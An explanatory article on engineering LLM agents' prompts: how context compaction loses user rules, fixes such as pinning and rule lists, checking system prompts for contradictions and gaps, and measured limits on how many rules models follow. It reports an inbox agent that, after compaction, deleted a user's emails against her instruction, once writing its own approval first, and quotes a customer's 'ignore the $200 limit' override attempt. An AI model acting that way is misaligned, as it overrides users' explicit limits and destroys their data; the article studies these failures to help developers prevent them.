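### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the loss

Salle and colleagues found that test scores mostly don't fall when compaction removes something important. They ran four models in one open-source harness, OpenCode, on ProgramBench and two other benchmarks: PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, and PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models. They then varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

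Scores barely changed with the compaction threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely compacted at all, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of compaction.

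They also compared five compaction strategies at the lowest threshold:

| Strategy | Effect on PaperBench scores |
|---|---|
| The model summarizes its own work | Baseline: 0.59 for GPT-5.4 and 0.38 for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Also clear old tool results | Close to baseline |
| Also save the full history in a file | Close to baseline, except GPT-5.3-Codex, which fell to about 0.24 |
| Remove stored reasoning before summarizing | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43, others held steady |
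| Use Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to write the summary | GPT-5.4 fell to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex to 0.18, Claude Opus 4.6 held steady |

None of the alternatives beat the default on any benchmark by more than the margin of error. The study used a handful of tasks and two runs per configuration, so it could easily have missed small differences, and the PostTrainBench results were too variable to support a conclusion.

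Salle and colleagues' explanation is that compaction does unusually little harm on these benchmarks. The goal is fixed from the start, nobody adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work stays on disk. After compaction, the agent can reopen the paper, read its own code and continue. But none of those files contains a ban on using the internet, so the agent can't recover that rule from them if compaction drops it. The score wouldn't reveal the loss either, because ProgramBench counts the tests that the finished program passes, and a copied program would pass them too.

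The shop's own tests could have the same weakness. After compaction, the agent can still get an order's amount right by looking it up in the database, but the instruction "don't cancel any yet" exists only in the conversation. To catch the problem, a tester could give that instruction early, force a compaction by lowering the threshold, and then tell the agent to continue.

### Keeping rules through compaction

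The simplest remedy is to restate the rule. In the inbox experiment, repeating it in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the remaining failures, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails. The user also has to know that compaction has happened, and a shop's customer normally won't.

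Asking the summarizer to preserve rules helps somewhat. When Wang and colleagues added such a request to Anthropic's standard prompt, retention in chats rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for another open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The request takes one sentence and is worth adding, but the summaries still lost most of the rules.

Keeping rules outside the summary works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting instruction into a separate list. The harness added the list after each summary, so the summarizer could not drop anything from it. This kept 90% to 95% of the rules, and the agent's choices complied with them 93% to 96% of the time. Part of the benefit probably comes from the list's position at the end of the context, where the model follows rules best.

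These results may overstate how well the extractor works. The inserted rules began with "For the rest of this session", which makes a lasting instruction easy to spot, and Wang and colleagues give no extractor results for the 126 natural rules. The extractor reads only users' messages, so it would miss the policy page that the refund agent looked up. It also adds rules without removing any, so if the customer later says "go ahead and cancel them", the list will still contain the instruction not to.

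Chen tested a similar method called pinning, in which the harness puts the exact text of the policy back into the context after every compaction. Pinning added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. Agents with the pinned policy still completed 99% of permitted requests. The inbox results suggest that pinning won't always work, because that agent deleted emails in 13 sessions even with the rule back in its context. Chen's tests ended in a single tool call, whereas the inbox agent still had a long job to do, with many chances to break the rule. It also ran on an older model.

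Saving the history or a rule to disk is less reliable than it sounds. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, and task scores didn't improve. They didn't measure whether agents recovered lost rules, but there is reason to doubt that they did. An agent looks something up when it notices a gap, and a summary that omits "don't cancel any yet" reads as if it were complete. After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw reported that it had saved her instruction to memory as a hard rule. That will help only if the harness loads the note after every compaction, which amounts to pinning.

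Another possibility is to check the summary before using it. In Slipstream, a system by Chen, Pan and colleagues, the agent keeps working from the full history while another model writes the summary. A judge model then compares the summary with the steps the agent has just taken, and the system repairs the summary if those steps relied on something it left out. This is meant to catch failures like one in which the agent was supposed to remove a function from one file and leave another file alone, but the instruction in the summary was to remove the function everywhere. Slipstream raised accuracy by up to 8.8 points with two fairly small models. But the judge checks the summary against only two to four steps on average, so it could easily miss the omission of a prohibition that becomes relevant an hour later.

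The shop should put every permanent rule for the refund agent in the system prompt. The harness should keep a list of what customers and managers say during a conversation and add it after each summary. Someone must also decide who can remove an entry, or the agent will keep refusing to cancel orders after the customer has agreed. Payments above $200 still need a check in code that works whatever the summary contains.

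## Finding contradictions and gaps in the prompt text

Compaction leaves the system prompt intact, but the rules in it may still contradict one another or fail to cover a situation. A developer can look for both faults by reading the prompt before running the agent. Programmers call this static analysis when they check code without running it. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes static analysis for agents too, with checkers that flag contradictory sections of a prompt and vague rules about when to escalate a case.

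The reviewer splits the prompt into blocks and labels each one by scope (what it governs) and force (must, must not, advice or information). The reviewer then compares the blocks in pairs.

### What counts as a conflict

Two instructions conflict if they are "impossible to satisfy simultaneously" (*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, 2026), such as "Respond in English" and "Respond in French". "Be brief" and "write 150 to 200 words" may be compatible because "brief" has no stated length, and the people who checked the examples in *ConInstruct* revised pairs like that. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) calls an impossible pair a hard conflict and a difficult but possible pair a soft conflict. An example of a soft conflict is having to write at least 300 words without repeating any.

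The refund agent's two rules conflict only above $200, so the reviewer has to look for a case where both rules apply and no action satisfies both.

Searching a prompt for opposing words turns up a lot of false leads. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) searched 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked. They found that 286 prompts contained instructions to be both brief and thorough, and 85 contained instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. They note that these pairs need not be contradictions. For instance, the company behind the coding tool Cursor set GPT-5 to write short messages but asked for detailed code, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*. The model can follow both instructions because one applies to messages and the other to code.

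### Comparing the blocks

In the Arbiter study, published in March 2026 and corrected that October, Mason carried out a review of this kind on Claude Code's prompt. It divided the prompt into 56 blocks and defined five checks:

| Check | What it looks for | Done by |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate against prohibition | One block requires what another forbids | Code and a model |
| Overlapping scope | Two blocks govern the same behaviour | A model |
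| Unclear priority | Signs of importance that don't settle which rule comes first | Code |
| Hidden dependency | One block affects another without mentioning it | A model |
| Exact repetition | The same text appears twice | Code |

Applying all five checks to every pair of the 56 blocks would take 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 checks, or 7,700 if each pair is counted once and no block is compared with itself. Most would be pointless, since a rule about emoji, for example, is very unlikely to contradict one about reading files. Mason therefore compared only blocks with suitable labels, such as overlapping scopes, which left 100 to 200 pairs.

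The review found 21 problems, but only four were direct contradictions, all involving the to-do list tool. The general instructions required the agent to "ALWAYS use" it, while the instructions for committing code and for pull requests (proposals to merge a change) prohibited it. An agent committing code has to break one of these rules. Limiting the general instruction to other kinds of work would fix the problem.

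Another 13 problems were rules that appeared in two or three places with slightly different wording. For example, the rule that the agent must read a file before editing it appeared three times in Claude Code's prompt. The three versions agreed, but a change to one could make it contradict the others. Two more problems concerned which instruction took priority. In one, the prompt encouraged the agent to run steps in parallel, while the commit procedure had a fixed order.

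The last two were hidden dependencies. In plan mode, Claude Code restricts the file-editing tools, and a general rule elsewhere forbids using the command line for file operations. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they can leave the agent with no permitted way to do something.

According to Mason, a program could have found 20 of the 21 problems by comparing labels, and only the plan-mode problem required a judgement about meaning. But Mason labelled the blocks by hand, and someone has to understand a block to label it, so the method isn't fully automatic. Nobody else labelled the prompt independently, so it's unclear how many problems the review missed.

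### Reading without a checklist

A checklist finds only the kinds of fault that someone thought to include. Mason therefore also gave language models the prompts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, with a deliberately vague request to read carefully and note anything interesting. Each model received the previous models' notes and an instruction not to repeat them. Ten models read Claude Code's prompt and reported 116 findings. Two models reported 15 for Codex CLI, and three reported 21 for Gemini CLI. On Claude Code's prompt, the sixth model added only 5 findings, but the seventh added 20.

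When Gemini CLI compacts a conversation, its summary follows a fixed format with no field for preferences that the user has asked the agent to save. Mason concludes that compaction will always delete those preferences. The prompt text doesn't establish this, because the harness might reload them from somewhere else. A developer could test this by saving a preference, forcing a compaction and checking whether the agent still follows it.

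The faults differed with the way each prompt was built:

| Prompt | Structure | Typical fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Monolithic: one long document | Contradictions between parts that seem to have been written separately | Always and never use the to-do tool |
| Codex CLI | Flat: short, with few features | Minor oddities | A "Responsiveness" heading with nothing under it |
| Gemini CLI | Modular: code joins separate sections | Sections that work alone but not together | Explain every tool call, but write under three lines and don't narrate tool use |

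This pattern is plausible and resembles what happens in ordinary software, but it rests on one prompt of each kind. Claude Code's prompt was also about five times as long as the others and was read many more times. Mason now describes the link between structure and faults as a hypothesis.

The readings cost $0.27 in total model fees. This excludes one reading that ran on a subscription and the human work of labelling blocks and checking findings.

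Little of that checking seems to have happened. The October correction withdrew a statement that a person had reviewed every finding, because Mason had recorded no verdicts. It also withdrew the claim that the models had confirmed one another's findings, which they could not have done because they were told not to repeat earlier notes. That instruction undermines a third claim, that different models notice different kinds of fault, since it would push any series of readers towards new topics. Mason now treats this claim as an open question, to be tested by having one model do all the readings. The readings of Claude Code's prompt continued until three models in a row voted that no more were needed, but the other two campaigns stopped at the first such vote.

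The correction did not change the counts or the quoted contradictions. However, the 152 findings from the open-ended readings are best treated as leads to check. The study also analysed only text, so it didn't show that any of these conflicts made an agent fail. OpenAI reports that early GPT-5 users saw much better performance after removing contradictions from their prompts, which is closer to evidence of harm in use, but it gives no figures.

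Mason also argues that the agent that has to resolve a conflict can't be the one to detect it. Other evidence suggests that detection depends more on what the model is asked to do than on which model is used. The models that Lee and colleagues tested nearly always raised a conflict when asked about it directly. In *ConInstruct*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% at detecting conflicts, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The shop can therefore use the same model to review the prompt and to run the agent, provided that the review is a separate request. The instructions in *ConInstruct* averaged only 139 words, so giving the model two rules at a time would be safer than giving it the whole prompt.

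### What a model does with a conflict

If nobody removes a conflict, the model has to deal with it on every run. OpenAI's guide says that contradictory instructions can be more harmful to GPT-5 than to models that just pick one, because GPT-5 uses up reasoning tokens trying to reconcile them.

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) studied which instructions models follow when instructions conflict. A system prompt differs from a user's message in that it comes first, has a different role in the chat format, and usually reads like a policy. The study separated these differences by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing its position, its role or the label that named its source. In one test, up to five instructions each demanded a different style of field name, such as camelCase or snake_case. The study ran 1,080 such scenarios on 14 models, most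 of them with reasoning on and off, for a total of 26 configurations. It used ordinary code to score nearly 1.9 million replies. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below leave out replies that followed none of the conflicting instructions.

Models followed the earlier of two conflicting lines in 72% to 95% of replies when both lines were in the same message, depending on the configuration, and in 23% to 63% when the lines were in separate messages. When both were in the system message, the range was 64% to 89%. With these models, the refund agent would probably pay the $260 customer more often if "refund entitled customers at once" came before the approval rule.

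Putting the more important rule first is still not a safe remedy. In *ConInstruct*, models were more likely to follow the later of two conflicting constraints, also within one message. That study used older models and writing tasks, and GPT-4o judged the replies, any of which might explain the difference. Elder and colleagues found no consistent effect of position across models, though they had excluded hard conflicts. A rule's position can also change without any edit to the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, models from GPT-6.2 onwards receive the text of one instruction field after the conversation, so upgrading from an earlier model may move the rules a developer put in that field.

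Some developers train models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. When a policy at the start of the conversation conflicted with a later line from another source, the two gpt-oss models followed the policy in 63% and 76% of replies. Alibaba's Qwen models did so in 6% to 42%. The training probably accounts for part of this gap, but the models also differ in other ways, including chat format. Counting replies that followed neither instruction lowers the gpt-oss figures to 35% and 51%.

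The training therefore seems to help, though not reliably, when a customer writes "ignore the $200 limit", but it can't set the priority between two rules in the same system prompt.

In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, Laddha and colleagues found that every configuration followed a policy less often when the policy was in the system message than when the same text was in a labelled user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Both versions came first in the conversation, but the chat formats put tool descriptions in the system message, so they could not tell whether the cause was the role or the policy's position next to those descriptions.

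The shop could instead number its rules by priority. Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a number and told the models that the lower number takes priority. Reasoning helped most Qwen models follow this scheme, and the best configuration chose correctly in 98.5% of replies that followed either instruction. But those correct replies made up only 87% of all its usable replies, and no configuration reached 95% by this stricter measure, even with two priority levels.

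The shop also can't expect the agent to report the problem. According to a keyword search, at most 2.9% of replies in any configuration mentioned a conflict. These were all models that anyone can download, and large commercial models may do better. In *ConInstruct*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned conflicts in 45% of responses when an instruction contained one or two of them, but GPT-4o failed to mention them in 97.5%. Telling a model to look for conflicts and ask about them can cause false alarms. With such an instruction, GPT-4o asked for clarification in 96% of cases with a conflict, but also in 40% of those without one. A refund agent that behaved like this would often ask customers about contradictions that don't exist.

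### Reviewing the refund agent's 40 rules

The refund agent's 40 rules make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. At a minute each, a person would need 13 hours to compare them all. Labels shorten the job:

| Rule | Scope | Force |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund entitled customers at once" | Issuing refunds | Must |
| "Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval" | Issuing refunds | Must not, until approved |
| "Transfer customers to a person only if they ask" | Transfers | Must not, unless asked |
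| "Apologize if a parcel arrived damaged" | Tone | Must |

Suppose nine of the 40 rules are about issuing refunds. They make 36 pairs. The reviewer starts with the pairs that combine a "must" with a "must not" and quickly finds the two conflicting rules. A search for "always" and "never" would have missed them, because neither word appears in either rule. The reviewer then confirms the conflict by applying both rules to a $260 refund.

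The shop has to decide what it wants, and then write it as a single rule:

> If a customer is entitled to a refund of $200 or less, issue it at once. If the refund is above $200, transfer the conversation to a person for a manager's approval. Do not issue the refund until a manager has approved it for this order.

The reviewer should then compare the new text with the other 38 rules. It conflicts with the transfer rule, because the $260 customer hasn't asked for a person. Comparing only the refund rules would have missed this, because the transfer rule was in a different scope. A model could check all 780 pairs, probably for a few dollars at most, and a person could read the ones it flags.

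A rewrite can easily leave part of a conflict in place, as an example in OpenAI's GPT-5 guide shows. A prompt for a clinic says never to schedule an appointment without the patient's explicit consent, but also to assign urgent patients a slot without contacting them. OpenAI's corrected version assigns the slot "after informing" the patient, but it keeps the consent rule, and informing patients isn't the same as getting their consent. Another line lets the agent hold a slot provisionally if it doesn't know whether the patient consents, so the model still has to reconcile the three instructions.

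Comparing pairs can also miss conflicts among three or more rules. Elder and colleagues give the example of limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the words per sentence, where any two are easier to meet than all three. The shop might have these rules:

- Settle every request within the conversation.
- Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval.
- Managers answer approval requests the next working day.

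An agent can follow any two of the three rules together, but a $260 refund makes it impossible to follow all three. Forty rules make 9,880 groups of three, so going through the whole prompt for each of a dozen realistic orders is more practical than checking every group.

Soft conflicts are hard to judge by reading at all. Elder and colleagues measure them by giving a model two rules at a time and checking how often it breaks at least one. For a set of $n$ rules, the conflict score is

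$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is how often the model fails the pair of rules $i$ and $j$. With Llama-3.3-70B, the average score rose from 0.24 for two rules to 2.03 for ten. Almost all of this increase comes from the number of pairs. Each rule has $n - 1$ partners, and dividing the score by that number gives about 0.23 at every size. A high $c_{ij}$ may also mean that one of the rules is hard to follow by itself, so a developer who uses the method should test each rule alone as well.

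### Gaps

A prompt can be free of contradictions and still not tell the agent what to do. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified if it omits an essential requirement, so that several inconsistent behaviours would all be valid. Writing out the possible situations is a good way to find such omissions. For the refund agent, the rewritten rule leaves these:

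| Situation | What the prompt tells the agent to do |
|---|---|
| Entitled, $200 or less | Refund at once |
| Entitled, above $200, not yet approved | Transfer for approval |
| Entitled, above $200, approved | Refund |
| Manager refuses | Nothing |
| No manager is available | Nothing |
| Unclear whether the customer is entitled | Nothing |
| Two refunds of $130 on the same order | Pay both at once, which the shop may not want |

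The model will still act in each of these cases, and it may well guess what the shop would have wanted. To measure how often models guess correctly, Yang and colleagues collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only 10 of the requirements for its task. Scripts and a judge model then checked the outputs against all 20.

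In 41.1% of the combinations of requirement, prompt and model, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather when it matters. The lower figure is more relevant to the shop, because most refund rules are conditional. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and current models are probably better at inferring unstated requirements. But no model could infer from general ability alone whether this shop treats two refunds of $130 as one of $260.

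Correct guesses were also unstable. Models' accuracy on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much between prompts as their accuracy on stated ones. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. A developer who likes how the refund agent handles a missing manager today could therefore lose that behaviour with the next model.

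Models follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows, so the prompt shouldn't try to state every requirement either. The shop has to choose which gaps to fill, and it can sensibly do so by considering how much harm a wrong guess would cause. OpenAI advises letting GPT-6.2 make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, but having it stop before irreversible actions. A clumsy apology does little harm, whereas the shop may never recover a refund it shouldn't have paid. The prompt should therefore cover the refund cases in the table and include a default for those that nobody thought of: "If no rule covers a refund, do not issue it. Transfer the customer to a person."

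Such a default can itself conflict with text copied from elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-5 guide has a sample paragraph for making agents more persistent that includes "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". In a refund prompt, that sentence would encourage the agent to settle doubtful cases by itself. The same guide warns that payment tools should require clarification at a lower level of uncertainty than search tools, so a developer who borrows the paragraph should limit it to lookups.

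The shop should also keep a list of the requirements it has deliberately left out of the prompt. Yang and colleagues recommend checking these along with the stated ones whenever the prompt or the model changes, because after an update the prompt may need to state a requirement that the model used to meet without being told.

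## How many rules a model can follow, and how to cut them

Each rule added to fill a gap in the prompt is another rule the agent can break. Whether a prompt has become too long depends mainly on how reliably the model follows each rule and how many rules apply to a given case.

### The basic calculation

Suppose that a model follows each applicable rule with probability $p$, and that breaking one rule makes it no more or less likely to break another. The chance that it follows all $N$ of them is then

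$$P = p^N$$

| Rules that apply | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 96% |
| 80 | 2% | 45% | 92% |

If an agent follows each of 40 rules 99 times out of 100, about a third of its answers break at least one. For the refund agent to follow all 40 rules in 95% of its answers, $p$ would have to be about 0.9987, or roughly one mistake per rule in 780 attempts.

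The shop can't find $N$ by counting the sentences in its prompt. The rule about apologizing for damage doesn't apply to a customer whose parcel arrived intact, but five tone rules that govern every message apply a total of 40 times in a conversation where the agent sends eight messages.

### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that $p$ stays the same however many rules there are, and that mistakes within one answer are unrelated. The first assumption is clearly wrong. The second is roughly true in some tests and badly wrong in others.

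Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues tested both assumptions in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025). They gave models writing tasks with one to ten compatible rules about form, such as words to include or a limit on length, and checked the answers with ordinary code. First they measured how often a model followed each rule when it was the only one, and multiplied these rates to predict how often the model would follow all the rules together. For ten rules, the prediction was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they instead measured each rate with the other nine rules present, the product was off by only 2 points. Mistakes within an answer were therefore nearly independent, but the success rate for each rule depended on how many others came with it.

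In an extreme example from their coding test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%.

Rules can also interfere with each other without contradicting each other. Elder and colleagues removed direct contradictions from their rule sets, yet Llama-3.3-70B followed 88% of the rules when there were two and 66% when there were ten. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts with up to 20 rules. These were closer to the rules a business would use, such as keeping sentences under 25 words or supporting every claim with a reason. Some pairs of rules were harder to follow together, while others were easier. For instance, a limit on sentence length probably makes a readability target easier to meet.

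In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva measured how closely rule failures were linked, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that two rules always fail together. The average was 0.017 for writing tasks with up to 12 rules. It was 0.89 for tasks where a model had to select objects in a picture, because a model that misread the picture broke many rules at once.

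The refund agent could also fail in the second way. If it reads $260 as $26, it may break the approval rule and several others in the same conversation. The formula overestimates how many conversations such failures affect, because they are concentrated in a few.

### Measurements on older and newer models

Results from 2025 are a poor guide to what models can do now. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) describes IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report that must contain up to 500 given words. When all 500 were required, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, OpenAI's o3 was almost flawless up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 declined steadily.

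*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*, by Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, reports a rerun in May 2026. The newer models included all 500 words, so the company raised the number into the thousands. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words at 5,000, though it had dipped at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused the task, apparently because certain combinations of words set off a safety filter. With more than 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

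These scores are the share of words included, so a model that scores 99% on 5,000 words has left out 50. That would matter a great deal if each word were a rule about payments.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had each model write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules that code could check, and counted an answer as compliant only if it followed every rule. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. The table gives the share of compliant answers out of 160 per model at each number of rules.

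| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen 35B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 85% | 73% | 59% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 59% | 45% | 35% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% | 12% | 10% | 9% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

At 80 rules, that comes to 4 compliant answers out of 800. At 120 and 160 there were none.

For Claude Sonnet 5, $p$ again falls as rules are added. Its 94% success rate with ten rules corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.994. If $p$ had stayed there with 40 rules, 77% of answers would have satisfied them all, but only 24% did. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time would satisfy all 80 rules in fewer than 2% of answers, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a model ignored its instructions.

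Arize's results look much better than Eliav's because Arize gave credit for each word, tested larger models, and used only one kind of rule, in a report with no set length. In Eliav's essays, a model had to fit dozens of required words into a fixed length while avoiding dozens of others. A model's limit therefore varies with the rules, the task and the scoring, so "up to 2,000 instructions" for keywords is a poor guide to how well a model will follow 40 rules on refunds.

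Rearranging the text doesn't remove the limit. Eliav wrote the same rules as a bulleted list, plain lines, flowing prose and a table, and no format was reliably best. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message changed the share of rules that models followed by up to 8.7 points at 160 rules, but it helped two models and hurt two others. But with 40 or more rules in prose or a table, Gemini 3.5 Flash followed far fewer of them than with plain lines, often because it output fragments of its own rule-checking instead of an essay. At 40 rules, the drop for prose was 18 points.

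Kutomanov proposes measuring a model's capacity to follow rules in fixed units, with an error estimate. The unit is one rule, an instruction to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. Each replacement is right or wrong, and no rule affects another. Capacity is the number of rules at which the share of correct replacements falls to a chosen level. At a level of 95%, GPT-4o mini's capacity was 37 or 38 rules.

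GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so that number doesn't apply to current agents. The method is more useful, because anyone who reports a limit with it has to state the level of success and the uncertainty. The level matters a lot, since at 95% per rule, a task in which each of 37 rules applied once would be done entirely right only about 15% of the time.

The choice of grader can distort results just as much. When Harada and colleagues used code to check answers against ten rules, 21.3% complied with all of them. With GPT-4o as the judge on the same test, the figure was 65.7%. With five rules, it was 57.4% using code and 81.5% using GPT-4o, so the judge's overestimate grew with the number of rules. A newer judge would probably do better, but code should check any rule that is exact, such as the amount of a refund.

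### Rules that apply to only some cases

These experiments use artificial rules that all apply at once, while most rules in an agent's prompt apply only under certain conditions. For a customer returning a $30 kettle, perhaps 12 of the refund agent's 40 rules apply. If $p$ is 0.99, the agent would follow all 12 in 89% of such cases, compared with 67% if all 40 applied. Kutomanov's experiment partly supports this objection. When every word in the text needed replacing, GPT-4o mini's capacity fell to 18 or 19 rules, about half its capacity when rules applied less often.

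But the model can still misjudge which rules apply. AgentIF, a benchmark that Kutomanov describes, combines system prompts from real agent applications with users' requests. Its constraints include conditions ("if this, then that") and requirements from tool descriptions. The best model satisfied every constraint in fewer than 30% of the prompts. Models did worst on constraints with a complex structure and those from tool descriptions, and the refund agent has both kinds.

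AdvancedIF reports better results. Experts wrote its 1,645 dialogues, some of which test requirements in a system prompt, and a judge model checks up to 20 criteria for each. GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of dialogues on average. Given how much GPT-4o overstated compliance, the true figure may be lower. Current models would probably score higher on both benchmarks, though a shop that handles thousands of refunds would notice even a 5% failure rate.

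Rules that always apply also become harder to follow as a conversation goes on. In SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark of 50-turn conversations, accuracy on a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last. With several constraints at once, it fell by more than 38%.

Extra rules sometimes make a model worse at the task itself. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Mittal in which a requirement about the form of the answer lowered one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. But in the coding test by Harada and colleagues, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable as style rules accumulated.

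### Deleting rules and measuring again

The simplest way to shorten a prompt is to delete something, repeat the same tests, and put it back if the results get worse. Researchers call this ablation.

Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measured loss on its coding tests. Some of the deleted rules had prevented bad mistakes by older models but were wrong in certain cases. One such rule was to write no comments in code by default, even though some users want comments and some code needs them. The new rule is to match the style of the surrounding code.

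The company also found conflicting instructions within single requests, which the model could usually resolve, but only with extra reasoning. It deleted examples of tool use because newer models followed them too closely, and it removed instructions that appeared in both the system prompt and a tool description.

In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu suggests checking each rule for exceptions, since the model receives it every time. A rule to "always verify" changes to a website's appearance, for instance, is poor advice when the user only wants one word changed. Older models still get the full prompt because they lack the judgement to do without it. A developer who moves a shortened prompt to a cheaper model may therefore have to restore some of the text.

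"No measurable loss" also depends on what Anthropic measured. Wu said the team optimizes mainly for whether Claude fixes the bug and passes the tests. The team was still building tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as Claude Code telling them it's time to go to sleep. If the cut made such behaviour more common, the coding scores might not show it.

In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI similarly recommends removing repeated instructions and examples from GPT-5.6 prompts and simplifying tool descriptions. In a sample of its internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and lowered costs by 33–67%, but the passage doesn't give the effect of each change separately.

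The cloud company Upsun followed Anthropic's example and cut about 80% of the prompt of a code-review agent. It also replaced the agent's four specialized reviewers with one. Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* reports the same quality on Claude Opus 5, at less than half the cost and in about 25% less time. Because Upsun made both changes together, the savings can't all be credited to the shorter prompt.

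The test set had only 25 cases, too few to detect a small loss of quality. Upsun had also removed five cases that the short prompt failed. It said the old prompt had passed them only because earlier fixes had left in a phrase that matched those cases. That is plausible, because developers who repeatedly adjust a prompt to pass the same tests will end up fitting it to them. But removing the cases that a new prompt fails can also make it look better than it is. The shop should write new cases of the same kind before it discards the old ones.

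Upsun gives a better argument for deleting rules in an account of another agent, which looks for performance problems. The agent found a problem but didn't report it, because of a narrow rule that somebody had added for an unrelated case and never removed. Upsun also found that a model asked to shorten part of a prompt usually doesn't, and tends instead to add another special case to fix the latest failure.

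Adding fewer rules in the first place avoids some of this work. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* recommends building up rule files gradually, since current models may not need instructions that were necessary six months ago.

### A controlled test of instruction files

The company accounts compare one prompt with another on tests the companies chose. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of coding agents with and without a project's instruction file. These files, often named AGENTS.md, typically describe how a project's code is organized and which tools and conventions to use.

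They collected 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file. Another 300 tasks came from SWE-bench, an established benchmark whose projects have no developer-written files, so the agents attempted those only with a generated file and with no file.

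Developers' files improved the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Generated files lowered it by 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks, which chance could also explain. The generated files raised costs by 20% and 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a file present, they also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. But descriptions of how the project was organized didn't help agents find the relevant files sooner.

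The study supports deleting general descriptions, but it's weak evidence for deleting specific rules. A task counted as solved if the code passed its tests, which didn't check whether the agent used the team's preferred tools or followed its conventions. All the projects were also in Python, which models handle well. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping instructions about unusual practices that the project doesn't document elsewhere.

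File length had no significant effect on success either. The files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words, which is short compared with many agents' system prompts, so the finding may not extend to those prompts.

### Loading instructions only when needed

A developer can also keep an instruction but take it out of the standing prompt. The harness gives the model a short list of instruction files, with a line on what each one covers, and the model opens a file when the task requires it. Anthropic calls this "progressive disclosure". It moved Claude Code's guidance on reviewing and verifying code into such files, called skills. The model must likewise search for the full descriptions of some tools before using them.

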